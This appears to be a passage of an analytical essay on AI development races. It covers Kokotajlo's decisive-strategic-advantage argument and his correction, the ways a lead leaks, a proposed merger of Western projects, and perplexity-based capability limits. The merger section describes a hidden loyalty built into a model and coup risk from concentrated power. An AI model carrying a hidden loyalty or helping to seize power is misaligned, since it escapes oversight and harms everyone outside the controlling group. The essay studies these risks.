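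Someone else pointed out that Kokotajlo's 30 years came from comparing large countries with the world, and that a company starts much smaller. OpenAI's $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 is less than a two-thousandth of the world's annual output, so it would have to double about 11 times to match the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of power, because Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and soldiers.

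#### Kokotajlo's mistake

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had made a "big mistake" that none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

He compares two projects with identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays exactly three seconds behind. The same thing happens with projects that improve themselves. Suppose a project's ability Y grows at a rate of Y²/12 per month, so that more able projects improve faster. The leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8:

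| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 3 months |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 months |

The leader is soon four times as able as the follower, and the lag hasn't changed at all.

If most new ideas are public, the follower's lag shrinks. Kokotajlo argues that public ideas help the leader and the follower equally. If the leader has 36 private ideas and 12 new ideas become public each month, the follower needs about three months to collect as many ideas as the leader has now. If public progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower needs only nine days, and the leader would have to keep 360 ideas private to stay three months ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely research is spread, the harder it is for one project to get a decisive lead.

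He still thought that a short lead could be decisive once progress was very fast, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start would probably get far enough ahead. Companies also gain less from each other's research now than they did in 2019, because the leading ones publish much less. If one of them did most of its research with its own unreleased AI, it might stay the same number of months ahead while its advantage in ability grew, as in the table.

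### How a lead leaks

Departing staff are the hardest leak to stop. A researcher who changes jobs can't legally take documents with her, but she will still remember which approaches failed. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor. xAI and Meta hired researchers from their rivals and still needed more than a year to get near the front, but much of that time went into building clusters and training models. A single idea can spread much faster. A company can let only a few people know the whole recipe, but this makes it harder for its researchers to help one another.

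A company can completely stop its own methods from leaking through papers by not publishing any. Papers can spread a method quickly. Moonshot had the optimiser Muon working on large models within a few months of its publication. But a rival can learn a lot from an announcement too. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better the longer it spent thinking. DeepSeek's R1 caught up about four months later. To stop this kind of leak, a company would have to hide what its model can do, which makes the model hard to sell.

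When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can get the finished model that day. The weights reveal the model's design but not necessarily how the developer trained it or on what data. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so open releases mostly help followers learn from one another. The leaders can also study what Moonshot and DeepSeek release without sharing anything comparable, as the leading project does in Kokotajlo's original model.

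Distillation can begin as soon as a rival can use the leader's model. It saves the rival a lot of compute, but it can't pass on abilities that the leader hasn't released. The leader can probably slow distillation by forbidding it, hiding the model's reasoning and looking for suspicious customers, but can stop it entirely only by keeping the model private.

A rival can also use a rented model for research without imitating it. Any laboratory can use Opus 5.5 to plan its experiments, and Physical Superintelligence proved its theorem with a model that Anthropic had not released. The rival learns nothing about how the model works but gets much of the benefit. The leader could prevent this too by withholding the model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and its customers could go to a competitor whose model is only slightly worse.

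Secrecy can't stop a rival from discovering an idea independently. Merton's cases suggest that several people often make the same discovery, and large laboratories working on similar problems are especially likely to do so. If an idea would take two years on average to leak through departing staff, and a rival would also take two years on average to find it independently, the leader would have it to itself for about one year on average.

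The remaining danger is theft. Stolen weights let the thief run the finished model immediately, though improving it takes more knowledge. Better security helps against hackers and spies, but Forethought doubts that a whole country could keep its technology to itself without a large, coordinated effort. The country would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, and it could hardly prevent foreigners from taking apart a chip or a robot. A forum commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagreed, arguing that people leak and spy at an ordinary human pace. If a country made progress 100 times as fast as usual, the ideas that reached its rivals would be badly out of date. This seems right for leaks and spying, but less so for distillation and rediscovery, which AI could also speed up.

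A leader that stopped publishing and used its best model only internally would close most of these leaks, though it would still lose staff and its rivals would still make discoveries. This is quite a strong position for a company that can afford it. Most of today's leaders can't, because they have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and need revenue from customers to pay for them.

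### Openness, mergers and limits

Companies and governments can also change the race on purpose, for example by choosing how much research to share. In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom expected more sharing to be mostly good in the short term. Around the arrival of very advanced AI, however, he thought open science and source code could bring competitors so close together that none could win while using a safety method that slowed development or reduced performance. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

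In Gan's model, by contrast, openness makes companies slow down, but only because they all have equal compute. Real companies could still win by having more chips, so Bostrom's worry would remain. Openness helps a small team most if the last step stays secret.

Another option is to merge all Western projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers both sides. A merger would end racing between Western companies, pool their compute and leave fewer systems to protect from theft. If it increased the lead over China, the project could slow down at the most dangerous moment and still stay ahead.

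The five American developers with the most computing power had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. At the growth rate in the *Meek Models* example, combining them would bring a little under six months of progress. This would be a one-time gain, and bureaucracy could cancel it out. Forethought adds that China might respond by merging its own projects, working faster and trying harder to steal the model.

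Its greatest concern is that a merger would concentrate power. Without competitors, a single project would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had built a hidden loyalty into it. This would make a coup easier. Forethought guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. Small teams would face one much larger rival instead of several, and they might have only one Western supplier to rent a frontier model from.

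Some leaders of AI companies now want a way to slow everyone down. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from having the option to pause frontier development, according to The Decoder. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed a proposal he and his co-authors have made for the United States and China to reveal much more of their AI research to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more willing to stop when each can see immediately that the other has stopped, which supports such openness.

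On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

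Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

Such a limit would affect who is ahead as well as how fast everyone advances. A leader that waited at the limit for six months would lose up to six months of its lead, because its rivals could keep advancing until they reached it too. A small team that hadn't signed the agreement could pass them all. A limit on perplexity could also miss the kind of system that a small team is most likely to build, because a brain-like AI of the sort Byrnes expects might be very capable but poor at predicting text.

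### Which leads would matter

A project needs a lead of only one day to be first in the strict sense. But xAI had the top-ranked model for about four weeks in 2025 and got no lasting advantage from it. A lead of weeks can bring attention and some customers, and it might decide who gets credit for a discovery, but rivals soon have something similar.

A lead of months is more useful than a shorter one. A small team that has to keep its idea secret for nine months while it scales up needs a lead of about that long. A large company can use a lead of a few months to sell a better product than anyone else and spend the money on chips. If its unreleased model is also much better at research, the company might start the next round of development with a longer lead.

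At today's pace, a project would probably need a lead of many years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A shorter lead would count for more if progress became faster. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, as in *Meek Models*, a three-month lead means having about 1.9 times as much effective compute. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would mean having more than 700 times as much. This part of Kokotajlo's argument still holds after his correction, though he would add that a three-month lead would then be very hard to keep.

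Even a large lead in software might not be enough for one company to outgrow the rest of the world's economy. Forethought considers how a company could do this without using force. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else, about $400 trillion worth. Starting with $1 trillion that doubled every month, it would need about nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would need almost nine years. Forethought now thinks much faster doubling is more plausible, but it still considers it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world this way, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

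A leader can also use its lead for safety, by testing a dangerous system for longer before using it or training a stronger one. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that the top American companies were zero to two months apart. With a lead that small, a company could wait at most two months before a rival caught up, unless the rival agreed to wait too.
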